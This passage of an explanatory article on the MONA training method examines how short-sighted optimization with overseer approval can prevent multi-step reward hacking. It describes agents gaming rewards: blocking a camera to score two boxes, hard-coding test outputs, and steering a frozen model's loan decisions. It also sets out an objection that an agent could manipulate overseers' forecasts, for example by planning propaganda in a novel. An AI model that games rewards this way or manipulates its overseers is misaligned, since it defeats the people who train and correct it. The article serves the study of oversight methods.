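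If the grader had checked only correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as good ones, and MONA would not have favored either. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that the grader probably scored comprehensive tests somewhat higher, although its instructions didn't mention this. The team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. MONA's success therefore depended partly on this slight bias in the grader or on the model's initial tendencies. The comparison is still informative because ordinary training with the same model and grader led to hacking.

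### An agent that blocks a camera

The second experiment uses a grid, usually four cells by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, or after 50 steps at most. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 for each step. The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it put both boxes in the hole.

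Suppose the honest solution takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15. Their returns are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, so an agent that maximizes total reward over the whole episode will use the hack whenever it has time.

The researchers computed the approval by calculating the future reward of a policy that always pushes in just one box. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy, so the agent gets no extra approval for doing it. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (the whole episode).

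An agent that optimized one step ahead with accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, starting with the initial positions where this hack took the fewest steps. With a long enough horizon, it always blocked the camera.

The researchers also added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to optimize to solve the task. The horizon at which it started to cheat changed little, so the range of safe and effective horizons narrowed. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without cheating. Lindner recalled the range as something like 5 to 15 steps. Random noise is a mild test, however, because a real overseer's mistakes may consistently favor certain bad actions.

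Another test started with an agent that always cheated. MONA trained it to push in just one box, in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. MONA's success therefore can't come only from keeping the agent from discovering the hack, because this agent had already learned it.

### A fixed horizon and a low discount factor

The horizon in this experiment is a cut-off, which works differently from a discount factor. Suppose the honest agent gets its reward on step 5, while the cheating agent gets its two rewards on steps 10 and 15. Ignoring the step penalty, a discounting agent cheats when γ⁹ + γ¹⁴ is greater than γ⁴, which happens when γ is above about 0.908. A γ of 0.8 would prevent cheating, but not if the second box were worth 7 instead of 1. An agent that counts only rewards from the next nine steps chooses the honest solution however much the second box is worth.

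A cut-off can also produce worse decisions than discounting. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two three-step paths with total rewards of 91 and −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second give these totals. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the better path by luck. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and picks the worse path, while one that looks three steps ahead picks the better path. A discounting agent would pick the better path at every γ, because that path's discounted total, 1 − 10γ + 100γ², is always positive and the other path's is always negative.

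This example also shows that a shorter horizon is not guaranteed to be safer. An agent could set up a long-term hack by accident if the first step happened to look good in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer's methods for forecasting an action's usefulness differ mainly in how much they depend on what actually happens. In the most cautious version, the overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and approves actions that would help. A less restrictive overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the task to end and uses the real later rewards as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

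Farquhar and colleagues found that making approval depend even partly on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks. In a third experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training led to a multi-step hack that MONA avoided. The researchers then replaced MONA's approval with the result a frozen copy of a model achieved by completing the task from that point. The agent learned to influence the frozen model's decision, and the hack returned even though the optimization was still short-sighted.

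Setting γ to 0 is therefore not enough. The approval must also exclude the consequences that the agent might exploit.

### Hacks within a single step

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming experiment, agents sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The penalty on code length discouraged this.

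Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, and that the designer can choose the size of a step. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible without letting the agent cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't reverse. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Nobody knows how short a step would have to be to be safe with a very capable agent, but it might be extremely short.

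### Good strategies the overseer can't foresee

An overseer who can't see why a plan is useful won't approve its early steps, even if the plan is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, an unusual and brilliant move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because human experts didn't expect it.

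Filan, who follows computer Go, finds the example less clear. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, though they weren't sure it was the best. Some of the computer's opening moves looked bad to people until they examined about ten moves of play. A panel of experts with time to analyze such moves might approve many of them.

Lindner expects MONA could produce agents well above human level, because people can often recognize a good research proposal they wouldn't have thought of. Filan suggests training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur to see how far it surpasses the amateur. This would be a good test because Go has an objective measure of skill and its games last about 200 moves.

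Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They argued that people could still detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems, so the loss of useful strategies wasn't worth it.

### Can the agent manipulate the forecast?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in 2020. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges each paragraph by predicting the finished book. The agent plans a bestseller containing pro-AI propaganda. The overseer reads the first paragraph, predicts the rest and approves, perhaps because the predicted propaganda is persuasive. This approval reinforces a manipulative plan before the agent has carried it out.

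Lindner accepts that such a plan could be optimal under MONA, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it. Each early step would have to earn more approval than the honest alternatives. In the discussion with Filan, whether this happens depends on what the overseer foresees:

| What the overseer foresees | Approval for the first step | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the good result nor the bad method | no extra approval | doesn't favor the plan |
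| The good result but not the bad method | high | reinforces the plan |
| Both | low | discourages the plan |

Lindner thinks the middle case is unlikely when one person thinks through a plan, but more plausible with a prediction market. Traders who noticed a hidden hack could bet on a high reward without revealing how the agent would get it. Filan adds the example of an agent that sets up a company. The overseer may correctly predict that the company will make money but not foresee the dishonest ways it will do so.

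### Does approval only move the difficulty?

Ngo argues more broadly that short-sighted training makes approval the hard part of the problem. A Go teacher needs to know which moves are good if they reward each move, but not if they reward only wins. Similarly, someone training an agent to send emails could normally wait for the reply before deciding on a reward, but with MONA the overseer has to judge the email without seeing the reply.

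The argument also has a mathematical form, which works like Pitis's construction of rewards for a fixed γ. Let M(s, a) be the total reward for an action under MONA, including the approval. For any γ below 1, define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of R has the same optimal actions as one that maximizes M with γ = 0. The value of γ alone thus can't make the approval safe.

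Ngo concludes that an overseer who can forecast well enough to train a highly capable agent can also be manipulated through those forecasts. If the forecasts are too vague to include the propaganda in a novel, they may also be too vague to show which bolts a rocket will need months later.

One reply is that mistakes in a person's approval of each action tend to do less damage than mistakes in an ordinary reward. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because its reward came from hitting targets along the course. A person judging each action would have seen that circling didn't help finish the race. But a person could also have corrected the ordinary reward after noticing the circling, so this example supports close supervision as much as it supports setting γ = 0.

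The mathematical equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with the reward signal. If the agent can interfere to increase its later rewards, as in the camera experiment, ordinary training reinforces the earlier actions that lead to the increase, while MONA gives those actions no credit for it. MONA therefore has an advantage when an agent can corrupt later rewards and the overseer's approval stays independent of them. But someone still has to provide approval accurate enough to train a capable agent.

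### Later tests

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines this problem in the same grid environment. It confirms the central result using reference data that the original team released, then tests five sources of approval, including classifiers that learn to predict approval. In short pilot runs with learned approval, no agent blocked the camera, but the agents were much worse at the task.

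These runs had only 768 to 3,072 training steps. If each training step is one move, the longest run covers about 61 full-length episodes. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to discover a hack that requires pushing several, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The short training may also explain part of the loss of capability.

The evidence for long tasks is limited too. Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments had only two steps, and the camera experiment had at most 50 in a very simple world. They also built a longer task in which two language models competed in a series of auctions, but ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion they expected, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Lindner said the team had originally planned more realistic tasks, but the models of the time didn't explore well enough to learn from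 them. By 2025 he expected such experiments to be much easier, and he most wanted to see MONA tested on agents that people were trying to make as capable as possible.
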